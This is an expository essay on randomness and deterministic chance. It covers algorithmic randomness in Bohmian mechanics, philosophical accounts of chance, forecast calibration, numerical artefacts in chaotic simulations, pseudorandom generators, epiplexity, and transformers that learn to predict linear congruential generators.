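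Randomness is also closely linked to chaos. *Randomness on Computable Probability Spaces* (2009) uses Claus-Peter Schnorr's slightly weaker definition of randomness, which involves fewer tests. It proves that a point is random in this sense exactly when it has the expected long-run statistics under every mixing rule that a program can compute. Every Martin-Löf random point meets this weaker standard, so it is a typical starting point for all of these chaotic systems.

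Martin-Löf's definition works for other measures too, so it doesn't settle which measure to use. Numbers that are random by the two-thirds measure, for example, have ones in two thirds of their places. *Probability Measures and Effective Randomness* (2007) proves that every number whose digits no program can print is random by some measure, and not merely because that measure puts weight on that one number. The objection about the choice of measure therefore also applies to Barrett and colleagues, who take the Born measure from quantum mechanics.

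### The adversary who knows every position

Barrett and colleagues propose a law for Bohmian mechanics that the initial arrangement of all the particles is Martin-Löf random with respect to the Born measure. They illustrate it with a long row of particles, each somewhere inside its own round wave packet. A magnet measures each particle's spin along some direction. If the magnet points upward, a particle in the top half of its packet gives "up" and one in the bottom half gives "down". If a random sequence of digits decides which half each particle starts in, the results repeat that sequence, so half of them are certain to be "up" in the long run.

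Suppose an adversary knows exactly where every particle is. The adversary turns each magnet so that the particle lies in the half that gives "up". A particle to the left of centre gets a magnet pointing left, and one near the bottom gets a magnet pointing down. Every result is then "up", even though the initial arrangement is perfectly random, and the same would happen with any other arrangement.

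Barrett and colleagues respond by limiting their guarantee to computable sequences of measurements. They argue that any experiment people can specify, carry out and repeat follows a computable procedure. The adversary's list of directions is not computable, because it contains information about the random positions of the particles. With this restriction, they prove in *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) that a random initial arrangement always gives a random sequence of results. If the experimenter repeats the same measurement on separate, identically prepared particles, the frequencies of the results are certain to approach the standard quantum values. This remains true if a program selects an infinite subset of the particles to measure.

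The restriction is needed because a random initial state guarantees the usual statistics only if the measurements are chosen without using information about where the particles are. The adversary's advantage comes from access to the state, not unusual computing power. A device that could locate each particle and point the magnet at it would need only a very simple program.

Bohmian mechanics presents a physical obstacle to building such a device. Locating a particle changes its wave function, and the particle's place within the new one is again unknown. Roulette presents no such obstacle, as Thorp and Shannon's success in casinos showed. The claim that all feasible experiments are computable would not have ruled out their method, which was computable given information about the wheel's motion.

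The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinitely many measurements. A Martin-Löf random sequence is still random if someone puts a million zeros in front of it, so the proposed law does not rule out any finite series of results. To get from the law to a prediction, Barrett and colleagues bring probability back as a degree of belief. They assume that the observer considers the order of the results irrelevant, and so has the same credence in "up" for every measurement. If half of the results are certain to be "up" in the long run, that credence has to be one half. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that the observer should treat the results like independent tosses of a fair coin, and so should confidently expect between 450 and 550 "up" results in the next 1,000 measurements.

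## Are these probabilities real chances or measures of ignorance?

If the universe is deterministic, its initial state already fixes the colour of tomorrow's first spin, however typical that state may be. Many philosophers, including David Lewis, conclude that a probability of one half can only measure somebody's ignorance. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes Lewis's view that a coin whose chance of heads is 0 or 1 cannot also have a 50% chance of heads. Lewis told those who wanted to reconcile chance with determinism that "it can't be done".

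Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say determinism rules out real chances. Philosophers widely accept that view but seldom defend it in print, and it carries substantial metaphysical commitments that science does not require. Jonathan Schaffer published one careful defence of it in 2007.

### Schaffer's tests

Schaffer's argument from credence uses a rule of Lewis's called the Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable person's credences before any evidence, let *X* be the proposition that event *A* has chance *x* at a certain time, and let *E* be any other admissible evidence. Then

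*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*.

Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of heads should be 50% confident of heads, whatever other admissible evidence they have. Evidence is admissible if it affects confidence in the outcome only by affecting beliefs about the chances. A record of earlier tosses is normally admissible, but a reliable message from the future giving the result is not. Lewis held that facts about the past and the laws of nature are generally admissible.

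If knowledge of the past and the laws is admissible, every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1. Suppose the wheel will stop on red tomorrow. The past and the laws together entail that it will, so a reasonable person who knew both would be certain of red, and the chance of red must be 1.

Schaffer also holds that an event with a positive chance must happen in some possible world with the same laws and the same past. There is no such world in which tomorrow's wheel stops on black. Finally, he holds that the laws and the past must entail the chances, and he thinks deterministic laws entail no chances except 0 and 1.

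Schaffer also links chance to causation, but sees no conflict between that link and determinism. Glynn thinks the link counts against Schaffer, because people commonly suppose that causes raise the chances of their effects. To check whether a hard push raised the chance of red, one compares the chance of red given the push with the chance of red given no push. If the push was bound to happen, "no push" had a chance of 0, and calculating the chance of red given no push requires dividing by zero. So if every chance is 0 or 1, no cause ever raises the chance of anything. The objection is weak, because Schaffer could explain causes in a deterministic world by what would have happened without them, rather than by chance.

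His other arguments are valid if the exact past counts as admissible evidence and "the laws" means all the laws. Most replies reject one of these assumptions.

### No evidence without a measure

Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, starts from how scientists use a theory. Nobody knows the exact state of the universe. A measurement narrows it down to a region of possible states, and paths from that region usually lead to many different outcomes. Deterministic laws fix each path but don't determine how to divide one's confidence among them. Experimenters ignore the possibility that a comet will destroy the apparatus, or that all the air in the room will collect in one corner. The laws permit both events, so the only reason to ignore them is that they are improbable.

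Testing a theory also requires probabilities. Suppose half of a wheel's sectors are red according to one theory and three quarters according to another, and 75 of 100 spins stop on red. This result is possible under both theories, because some set of starting speeds would produce it on either wheel. If the speeds have a smooth density, the result is about 480,000 times as probable under the second theory, which is overwhelming evidence for it. But if the density were three times as high over each red band as over the black band beside it, the result would be as probable under the first theory as it is under the second with a smooth density. Without some measure over starting speeds, the spins would hardly favour either theory.

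Ismael argues that this measure describes the world and not just the scientist's ignorance. Her example is a factory that makes cubes with sides up to 2 centimetres long. If the side lengths are spread evenly, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If the face areas are spread evenly, only a quarter do. No principle of reasoning can decide between these answers, because the right one depends on what the factory actually produces. Equal credences also don't always express ignorance. For example, a dinner guest who thinks sea bass on quinoa is exactly as likely as all other dishes combined seems to know a lot about the menu.

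This shows that a forecaster needs a measure and can be wrong about it, but not that the measure consists of chances. Hemmo and Shenker can agree that physicists need a measure while treating it as a convenient summary of past frequencies. Ismael objects that if the measure were a matter of personal opinion, the choice between theories would be too. But a summary of frequencies is also constrained by evidence, so her argument doesn't settle what makes a measure correct.

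### The best summary of everything that happens

Lewis's own theory of laws suggests an answer. He thought of the laws of nature as the best summary of the world's whole history, judged by its simplicity, its strength (how much information it gives about what happens in various situations) and its fit (the probability it gives to the actual course of events). The chances are the probabilities in that summary.

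Suppose a world consists of 1,000 spins, about half of them red. One summary of it lists every result, which fits perfectly but takes a thousand entries. Another is the rule that each spin independently has a probability of one half of stopping on red. The rule takes one line but gives the actual sequence a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the rule better balances simplicity and fit, one half is the chance of red, and this reasoning does not require the spins to be undetermined.

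Barry Loewer applied the idea to a deterministic universe, using three assumptions from David Albert: Newton's laws hold, the universe began in a highly ordered (low-entropy) condition, and the probability distribution over the exact initial states is uniform. Together, these assumptions yield all of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles. Loewer argues that they are simple and very informative, so they are a good candidate for the best summary, and their probabilities are therefore chances.

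Schaffer proposes a rival summary that keeps Newton's laws but replaces the probability distribution with the exact initial state, so it entails every detail of history. Carl Hoefer pointed out that Lewis never explained how much simplicity the summary would lose by including that state, which might count as infinitely complex or as a single extra proposition.

In the doubling map from the earlier sections, for example, the binary digits of the starting number are the sequence of readings, so stating the number exactly takes as long as listing everything that ever happens. If simplicity means brevity, Schaffer's summary of this system is no simpler than that list, except for the rare starting numbers that a short program can produce. But Lewis's theory doesn't require simplicity to mean brevity, so Loewer's chances depend on a standard of simplicity that philosophers haven't settled.

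In Hoefer's own version, which he developed with Roman Frigg, rules about genetics, weather or machines can enter the best summary on equal terms with rules about particles. The version therefore does not derive every probability from the initial state of the universe. This is closer to how scientists work, since meteorologists do not derive their forecasts from that state either.

In any such account, chances must stay close to what actually happens. Some philosophers dislike this because of cases like Strevens's universe, where 90% of the draws from a half-red urn happen to be red before the universe ends. The best summary of those draws would probably give red a chance of about 0.9, but Strevens thinks the chance is one half. However, the two sides disagree only about draws that nobody ever makes, so no forecaster in that universe could win or lose a bet over it.

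### A pea with two chances

Glynn defends real chances by pointing to probabilistic laws, such as Mendel's laws of heredity. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants that each carry one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant. An offspring has round peas with probability 3/4 and green peas with probability 1/4, and the two traits are independent, so it has round, green peas with probability 3/16.

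Mendel's laws do not depend on whether particles move deterministically. Biologists use these laws to predict, explain and work out what would have happened in crosses that nobody made. Mendel confirmed them with about 29,000 plants. Glynn concludes that the laws are genuine laws and that the probabilities they entail are genuine chances.

If particles do move deterministically, though, their laws give the same pea plant a chance of 0 or 1 of having round, green peas. Glynn proposes that a chance depends on a level of description as well as on an event, a time and a world. The chance of rain on Friday can be 30% on Monday and 80% on Thursday without contradiction. Likewise, the chance of round, green peas can be 3/16 at the level of genetics and 0 at the level of particles.

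Schaffer's tests then need a small change, so that each uses only the laws of the level in question. The genetic laws and the past entail a 3/16 chance of round, green peas, as the test for laws requires, and they leave such peas possible. In the test for credence, the exact past combined with the laws of particles is inadmissible because it bears on the peas directly rather than through the genetic chance. Hoefer had made the same point about admissibility in 2007.

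Glynn also gives a reason to prefer the revised test for possibility. Suppose the particles are not quite deterministic, so that they make round, green peas almost certain but an extremely improbable quantum event could still produce another kind. Schaffer's test then allows the genetic chance of another kind to be 13/16. If the quantum event were impossible, the test would require that chance to be 0, even though the genetics would be the same. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility could make so large a difference.

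This is a good argument against Schaffer's test for possibility, but the problem about credence is harder to solve. Glynn finds it plausible that someone who knew all the laws and the exact past should reason from the particles and be certain of the outcome. The genetic chance therefore guides only people who lack that knowledge. In an indeterministic version of quantum mechanics, by contrast, complete knowledge of the past would still leave an atom's decay uncertain. The two probabilities differ in this respect whether or not both should be called chances.

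### Branching histories

List and Pivato defend chance while admitting the whole past as evidence. They also accept Schaffer's tests, except that they replace the one for causation. But they apply all of the tests to histories described at a single level.

Their example is a close relative of the doubling map. A number *s* between 0 and 1 becomes 2*s* if it is at most ½ and 2 − 2*s* if it is larger. An observer sees only the label A for numbers up to ½ and B for the rest. Here are two starting points:

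| Time | Start at 1/7 | Label | Start at 1/5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | A | 1/5 | A |
| 2 | 2/7 | A | 2/5 | A |
| 3 | 4/7 | B | 4/5 | B |
| 4 | 6/7 | B | 2/5 | A |

Each exact number has only one successor, but the history A, A, B can be followed by either A or B, so the labels are indeterministic. The starting numbers that produce A, A, B are those between 1/8 and 1/4. Those below 3/16 give B next and those above it give A, so the interval splits in half. The same happens at every later step, so it is natural to treat the labels as tosses of a fair coin.

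This probability passes List and Pivato's test from the first section, under which a probability is pure credence if complete information about the past would change it to 0 or 1. At the level of labels, the past is only a string of As and Bs, and no such string determines the next label. The probability of one half in the first section's four-state cycle fails the test because two labels in a row reveal the exact state, so it reflected only ignorance, even at the level of labels.

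Before a gambler throws a pair of dice, the chance of two ones is 1/36. After the throw, if a barrier hides the dice from a second player, that player's credence in two ones is still 1/36, but the chance is now 0 or 1. List and Pivato object that anyone who treats both probabilities as measures of ignorance cannot make this distinction. That seems too strong, because someone who rejects deterministic chance can still distinguish the second player, who lacks a fact that anyone at the table could see, from the gambler before the throw, who lacked microscopic facts that nobody could see.

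Branching also doesn't determine the probabilities. List and Pivato admit that the same set of label histories is compatible with many probabilities other than one half, which they favour because it treats A and B alike. Branching therefore still requires a choice of measure, as typicality did.

They reply that Schaffer mixes levels. On their view, the chance of getting B next is a function of label histories, so asking for its value given the exact starting number is meaningless. Kinney (2021), in *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, objects that this depends on one particular way of relating coarse events to fine ones. He proposes another, in which a coarse event is a set of exact histories and must contain the finer event that it coarsens. "B at time 4" is then the set of exact histories that have B at time 4. Both kinds of event belong to the same collection, so the probability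 of the coarse event given the exact one is defined, and in a deterministic system it is 0 or 1.

Kinney's objection seems right, though limited. List and Pivato note that their coarse events have the same mathematical structure as a subset of the fine ones, so coarse events can always be translated into fine ones. Their ban on mixing levels is therefore a decision about how to use the word "chance" rather than a mathematical requirement.

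List and Pivato answer critics who insist that only the bottom level counts by saying that there may be no bottom level. Any random process could rest on a deterministic one. The exact state could consist of a book that records the whole history, past and future, and a clock that points to the current page. The book never changes and the clock advances regularly, but an observer who sees only the current page sees the original random process. Conversely, any deterministic system could rest on a random one that includes an invisible coin with no effect on anything else. Deterministic and random layers could therefore alternate forever. But List and Pivato offer these constructions only as proof that such layers are possible, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks that physics has a bottom level.

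### What would be reasonable before any evidence

Deterministic chance can look both subjective and objective. A casino that uses a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew about the loading, which suggests that the odds belong to the die. But Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up as it started. An ordinary toss might have the same starting conditions as one of the machine's, and the only obvious difference is that people can predict the machine, which suggests that the odds depend on what people know. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow tries to explain why chance looks both ways.

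Gallow's account builds on Myrvold's, which begins with reasonable credences about the starting conditions. The trouble is that evidence can make odd credences reasonable. A gambler with a convincing tip that the wheel will stop on black should favour the speeds that lead to black, but the tip doesn't change the chance of black. Gallow therefore uses the credences that would be reasonable before any evidence at all, given only the dynamics:

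chance of an outcome = *f*(starting conditions that lead to it | the dynamics),

where *f* is a reasonable initial credence function. A statement about chance thus combines a claim about how the world works with a claim about what it is reasonable to expect. Given some modest assumptions about rationality, a version of Lewis's Principal Principle follows as a theorem.

One process can then have several chances. In Gallow's example, a slot machine starts from a seed number and calculates each later number by a fixed rule. The 300th pull pays out if the 300th number lies between 0.222 and 0.223. The casino's owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to choose among them, and only the third seed leads to a payout on that pull. The chance of that payout is about 1/1,000 under the rule that runs from the seed to the payout, and 1/6 under the rule that runs from the die to the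 payout.

In Gallow's view, the chances of 1/1,000 and 1/6 both exist, but someone who knows the whole story should bet according to 1/6. Out of 6,000 such machines, about 1,000 would pay out, rather than the six or so expected from a chance of 1/1,000. The Principal Principle explains why the bettor should use 1/6. The knowledge that a die chose among six seeds, exactly one of which pays out, is inadmissible for the chance of 1/1,000 because it bears directly on what the seed was, but it is admissible for the chance of 1/6. Going back to the earliest starting conditions would give the wrong answer, because the owners picked the six seeds before they rolled the die, and a rule that starts from both events gives 1/1,000 again.

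Loewer doubts that credences can explain anything physical, since people's ignorance of a gas's state does not make it spread. Gallow agrees, and holds that the dynamics alone explain why about half of a long series of coin tosses land heads. Facts about credence show only that we should expect this result, which is part of what makes the explanation good. Gallow's account also allows a fair coin to land tails every time, however unlikely that is. On Lewis's theory, a chance of one half rules out a history in which every toss lands the same way, a consequence that Lewis called "certainly very peculiar".

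The weak point is the claim that some credences are unreasonable before any evidence. Gallow suggests that nobody should distinguish sharply between very similar possibilities without a reason. This rules out a density with a spike over every red band, provided that speeds count as similar when they are close on an ordinary scale. Gallow leaves it to others to explain why ordinary variables are the right ones. The principle is enough to make the chance of red on a roulette wheel close to one half, but it does not settle the chances for Ismael's cubes, because an even spread of lengths and an even spread of areas are both smooth yet give different answers. Gallow accepts that in such cases the chance may have no definite value within a wide range.

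### What a forecaster needs from a probability

Höltgen thinks the search for true probabilities is a mistake, whether or not the world is deterministic. Every probability, including the odds at roulette, is the output of some prediction method. Those odds seem to belong to the wheel because further information seldom changes them. If doctors put a woman's risk of breast cancer at 87% because of a genetic mutation, that number depends on the features they chose and on data about other women. It may be very useful, but no measurement of her alone could show that it is correct.

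Probabilistic forecasts are useful because of their calibration. Höltgen proves that if the forecasts are calibrated on each group of events with the same stakes, the total benefit a person expects equals the total they get. So among the policies for which the forecasts are calibrated in this way, the one with the highest expected benefit also has the highest actual benefit.

Höltgen's example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 1 unit of inconvenience, and being caught in the rain without it costs 3. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected costs are 1 − *p* with the umbrella and 3*p* without, so it is worth carrying when *p* is above 0.25. Suppose that it rains on 34 days out of 100, and that three people follow this rule with different forecasts:

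| Forecasts | Days on which it rained | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 34% every day | 34 of 100 | 66 |
| 10% on 40 days, 50% on 60 days | 4 of the 40, 30 of the 60 | 42 |
| 10% on 40 days, 50% on 60 days | 16 of the 40, 18 of the 60 | 90 |

The probabilities in each of the three sets of forecasts add up to 34, the number of rainy days, so each set is calibrated over the whole period. The third set is not calibrated within its two groups, and the person who relied on it expected a cost of 42 but paid 90, more than carrying an umbrella every day would have cost. Relying on the first set cost more than relying on the second because the first, though calibrated, is uninformative. Someone who knew exactly when it would rain would pay nothing.

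Past calibration is also evidence of future calibration. If a method's average error over a large population of cases is 0.2, fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. A good record over 500 cases is therefore unlikely to be luck, as long as those cases fairly represent the ones to come. An opponent who chooses the later cases can make them unrepresentative. Calibration is also less useful to someone facing a single grave decision, such as whether to have an operation, because a few forecasts are unlikely to match the outcomes exactly.

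Höltgen's approach helps show how little of the dispute about chance matters to a forecaster. Schaffer has no reason to deny that a gardener who knows only Mendel's laws should give round, green peas a probability of 3/16. Glynn can likewise accept that someone who knew every particle and could do the calculation should be certain of the result. Gallow acknowledges that an opponent who accepts all the same claims but says "epistemic probability" instead of "chance" disagrees only about a word. The remaining disputes, about what explains frequencies and what would happen in universes unlike ours, are real but do not affect forecasts.

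Forecasts depend on which evidence we let override a probability. A gambler offered odds of 100 to 1 on the slot machine's 300th pull should refuse the bet if the probability of winning is 1/1,000 and accept it if the probability is 1/6. Gallow's reasoning about admissible evidence shows which probability is right. Ismael's argument also matters, because a forecaster who assumes the wrong spread of starting conditions will lose money whatever the spread is called.

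Forecasters can also use List and Pivato's test to determine whether a longer record of the same observations would help. It would help with the four-state cycle but not with List and Pivato's own example, whereas a finer instrument would help with both. Calling an outcome a matter of chance therefore does not mean that there is nothing left to measure. Thorp and Shannon's device, for example, predicted roulette using measurements that the standard odds ignore.

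## When may a computer program be treated as random?

Thorp and Shannon had to measure a roulette wheel before they could predict it, and no measurement of a physical wheel is exact. In an online casino game, the wheel's angle and speed are numbers in a computer's memory, so anyone who can read the memory knows the wheel's exact state. They could also copy the program and run the copy ahead to see where the wheel will stop.

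Running a copy of a chaotic program can predict its behavior exactly. Heninger's limit of twelve bounces for predicting a real pinball arises because tiny errors in the ball's measured position multiply. A copy of a simulated pinball table starts with no error, so it gives the ball's exact position after a thousand bounces, provided it receives the same flipper presses.

People who play online card games are right to use probabilities even when the program dealing the cards is deterministic. They use them because they can't see the program's starting state, lack the computing power to work out what it will do, or both, not because of measurement error.

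### Chaos that runs out of digits

A chaotic rule does not necessarily produce random-looking behaviour when run on a computer. The doubling map uses up one binary digit of its starting number at every step, but double-precision arithmetic, the usual format for scientific work, keeps only 53 significant binary digits. As the map shifts these digits to the left, the computer fills the empty places with zeros.

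Here are the last steps for a start at 0.3, which the computer has to store as a fraction about 10⁻¹⁷ too small:

| Step | Exact value | Value in the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.1875 |
| 51 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 52 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 53 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 54 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.4 | 0 |

*When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2005) proves that the doubling map, run on a computer, takes every starting number to zero. A number whose last nonzero binary digit is in place *L* reaches zero after exactly *L* steps. For numbers chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, *L* averages about 53, and it never exceeds 1,074. List and Pivato's relative of the doubling map, which produced the labels A and B, takes one step longer on average. Li ran it from 1,000 starting numbers and found an average of 54.03 steps. Once the program reaches zero, every label is A, so the fair-coin model, which is exactly right for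 the ideal rule, is wrong for nearly all of a long run of the program.

Other errors are harder to notice than the collapse. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, replaced the 2 in the doubling map with other multipliers. They used single-precision arithmetic, which has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so they could work out where each one leads. Because there are finitely many states, every run ends in a cycle. They averaged *x*, *x*² and so on up to *x*¹⁰⁰ over these cycles, weighting each cycle by the share of starting numbers that lead to it. These averages are what a scientist would get from infinitely many runs of infinite length.

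With a multiplier of 3/2, the ideal map has cycles of every length from three upwards, but the program has only ten cycles, the longest of 11,050 steps, and some of its averages are wrong by about 7.5%. With 4/3, the error reaches 14%. Odd whole-number multipliers give far smaller errors. With even ones, the program's values fall to zero, as they do with 2.

*Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) found that higher precision always brought the statistics closer to the exact ones for multipliers between 1 and 2. This largely overturns an earlier claim by Boghosian, Coveney and colleagues that more precision would not fix the errors. The statistics stay wrong at every precision only for 2 and the other even multipliers, because the usual formats double a number and subtract 1 without rounding, so no new digits enter. In a different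 format, which does round when it subtracts, the doubling map kept going and came much closer to the right statistics.

Simulations with more variables also run much longer before they repeat. Klöwer and colleagues ran a simple model of the atmosphere in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers very coarsely. The longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables and about 33 billion with nine. If the trend continued, a climate model with a million variables would take roughly 10^100,000 steps to repeat.

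For some chaotic rules, mathematicians can prove that every computed history stays close to some true history forever. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) explains why the computed statistics may still be wrong. Every computed history eventually repeats, but almost no true history does, so the true history near a computed one may be highly atypical. In the doubling map, the computed history is itself a true history, but it starts from one of the exceptional numbers with finitely many binary digits, the only numbers a computer can store. The paper adds that the statistics are usually right in practice, and that most people don't check them.

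For an agent inside a simulation, the correct frequencies are the ones the program produces, even where they differ from those of the equations the programmer had in mind. A proof about those equations is only indirect evidence about the program's frequencies.

### A short seed and a long sequence

Programmers who want random-looking numbers usually rely on a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random to a stated class of observers. Gallow's slot machine had a generator of this sort. Among the simplest are linear congruential generators, which multiply the current number by *a*, add *c*, and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number *m*, the modulus:

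*x* → (*ax* + *c*) mod *m*.

With *a* = 5, *c* = 3, *m* = 16 and a seed of 7, the sequence is

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then it repeats. Each number from 0 to 15 appears once, so the frequencies are perfectly even. But odd and even numbers alternate, and anyone who knows the form of the rule and the modulus can work out the whole sequence from its first three numbers. The differences between those numbers are −1 and −5. Each difference is *a* times the one before (ignoring multiples of 16), so *a* must be 5. Since 5 × 7 + *c* has to leave a remainder of 6, *c* must be 3.

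Even frequencies are therefore a poor standard for a generator. Cryptographers use a much stricter one, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out. Let *G* be a program that turns a seed of *k* bits into a longer string of *n* bits. Let *D* be any test that reads a string and answers 1 or 0, where the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*. Then *G* is a pseudorandom generator if

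|P(*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1) − P(*D*(*u*) = 1)|

is negligible for every such test, where *s* is a uniformly random seed and *u* is a uniformly random string of *n* bits. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*k*, 1/*k*², 1/*k*³ and every other fixed power as the seed gets longer.

No generator could meet this standard if the tests had unlimited time. A 100-bit seed has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so a generator that expands it to 1,000 bits can produce at most one in 2⁹⁰⁰ of the possible strings. A test could try every seed and check whether any of them produces the string being tested. At a billion seeds a second, that would take about forty trillion years.

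### Guessing the next bit

A forecaster may care more about predicting the next bit than about telling pseudorandom strings from random ones. Finzi and colleagues credit the computer scientist Andrew Yao with showing in 1982 that the two tasks are equivalent. A generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient program, given the bits so far, can guess the next one with a probability of success more than negligibly above one half.

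A program that predicts the next bit of generated strings can serve as a test, since we can check whether it guesses correctly more often than chance. Conversely, a test that distinguishes generated strings from random ones can be used to predict a bit. A string can take its first *i* bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As *i* goes from 0 to *n*, such strings change from completely random to completely generated. If a test distinguishes the two extremes with an advantage of ε, its probability of accepting must change by at least ε/*n* at some step. That step changes only whether one particular bit comes from the generator or the coin, so a program can use the test to guess that bit correctly with probability at least ½ + ε/*n*.

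The equivalence is a theorem, but the existence of pseudorandom generators depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient program can reverse them more than a negligible fraction of the time. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems to be much harder.

Practical generators depend on more specific assumptions. The machine-learning library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, so they are only as unpredictable as the cipher is strong. New attacks can reduce confidence in a cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, and a serious weakness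 in a newer scheme for digital signatures. Neither result affected systems in use.

A generator that meets the definition guarantees more than bits that are hard to guess. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. If it ran noticeably slower with generated numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two kinds of numbers apart, which the definition rules out.

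The same argument covers an agent in a computed environment. If an agent won noticeably more at cards with truly random shuffles than with generated ones, its winnings could be used to test whether a source of shuffles was truly random. No such test can work if the agent and the game both run efficiently, the seed is uniformly random, and the agent has no access to the seed except through the cards. Under these conditions, the agent loses almost nothing by treating the generated shuffles as random.

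This justification is in one way better than the one for the roulette wheel. The argument about generators covers every feature that an efficient program could detect, including patterns that nobody has thought of, while the method of arbitrary functions covers only particular outcomes, such as the colour. But the argument about generators depends on an unproved assumption about computation, and the theorem about the wheel does not.

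### Measuring what a limited observer can't predict

Claude Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, ignores the observer's computing power. If a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has an entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. No program's output is random by Martin-Löf's standard either. But to an observer who can't find the seed, the million bits look like a million coin tosses.

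Finzi and colleagues therefore define unpredictability relative to a time limit *T*. Let *X* be the data, and consider every program *P* that can calculate a probability for any possible data within the limit. One way to send the data to somebody else is to send the program, which takes |*P*| bits, followed by the data compressed with the program's probabilities, which takes log₂(1/*P*(*X*)) bits. Let *P*\* be the program that makes the expected total

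|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))]

as small as possible. The second term, for *P*\*, is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, the part that remains unpredictable. The first term is the *epiplexity*, the length of the best program, which measures how much structure an observer with that much time can make use of.

A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a short program that assigns probability one half to each value of each bit. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. For a pseudorandom generator with *n* bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy for efficient observers lies between *n* − 2 − *n*ε and *n* + *c*, and that the epiplexity is at most *c* + *n*ε, where ε is the largest advantage of any efficient test and *c* is a constant. So, apart from small corrections, the best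 efficient model of a good generator is a fair coin, and an efficient observer learns nothing more by studying the output for longer.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate these quantities by training neural networks. A network's loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data using the network's predictions. The loss that remains after training estimates the time-bounded entropy. The area between the loss curve and its final level roughly estimates the epiplexity, because it reflects how much the network has learned.

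### Three rules on a row of cells

Cellular automata make good test cases because their rules are simple. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

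Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They did this for three rules, using 100 million tokens (the units of data a language model processes) for each.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of the left neighbour | Loss quickly fell to its minimum; low entropy, low epiplexity |
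| 30 | The left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | No progress; maximal entropy, no epiplexity |
| 54 | The cell itself, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Slow, continuing progress; medium entropy, high epiplexity |

Rule 15 flips every cell's value and moves the row one cell to the right. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out, so the model only has to copy the row with a shift. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide, and a model can keep learning more about them. The models could learn nothing under rule 30, so the best they could do was assign each cell's value a probability of about one half.

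The models saw the whole starting row, and the rule never changed, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the first was zero. They failed because they had to produce the final row directly, without writing out the rows in between. A laptop could compute every cell correctly, since 48 steps on 64 cells require only 3,072 updates. Finzi and colleagues call the results of rule 30 inherently intractable to predict with limited computation, but the limit in this experiment was very tight.

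Their other experiments confirm that apparent randomness depends on the observer. When they applied rule 30 only eight times, a model learned to predict the last row from the first as well as possible. It never did as well at predicting the first row from the last. Rule 30 is thought to be a one-way function, although cryptographers don't use it.

Another experiment applied rule 30 four times to 32 cells and hid the first *h* cells of the starting row, which then acted as a small seed. The models eventually reached the best possible predictions, but the computation needed for training roughly doubled with each extra hidden cell, as one would expect if a model had to run all 2ʰ possible values of the hidden cells and discard those that didn't match.

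Another model was trained on rule 54 to write out the intermediate rows one after another. With little computing power, it did worse than a model that jumped straight to the final row. Above a certain threshold, it suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly and no longer needed a long list of facts about travelling patterns. A stochastic model of rule 54 is therefore reasonable for an observer below the threshold, but an observer above it doesn't need one.

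### Networks that learn to predict generators

Many programs use pseudorandom number generators that were not designed to stop a determined observer from predicting their output. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn to predict some of these generators from examples alone.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators and tested them on sequences with new values of *a* and *c*. The transformers succeeded with moduli up to 2³² when the modulus was the same as in training, and a single layer was enough for a modulus of 2,048. When the modulus was also new, they needed at least three layers and succeeded with moduli up to 2¹⁶.

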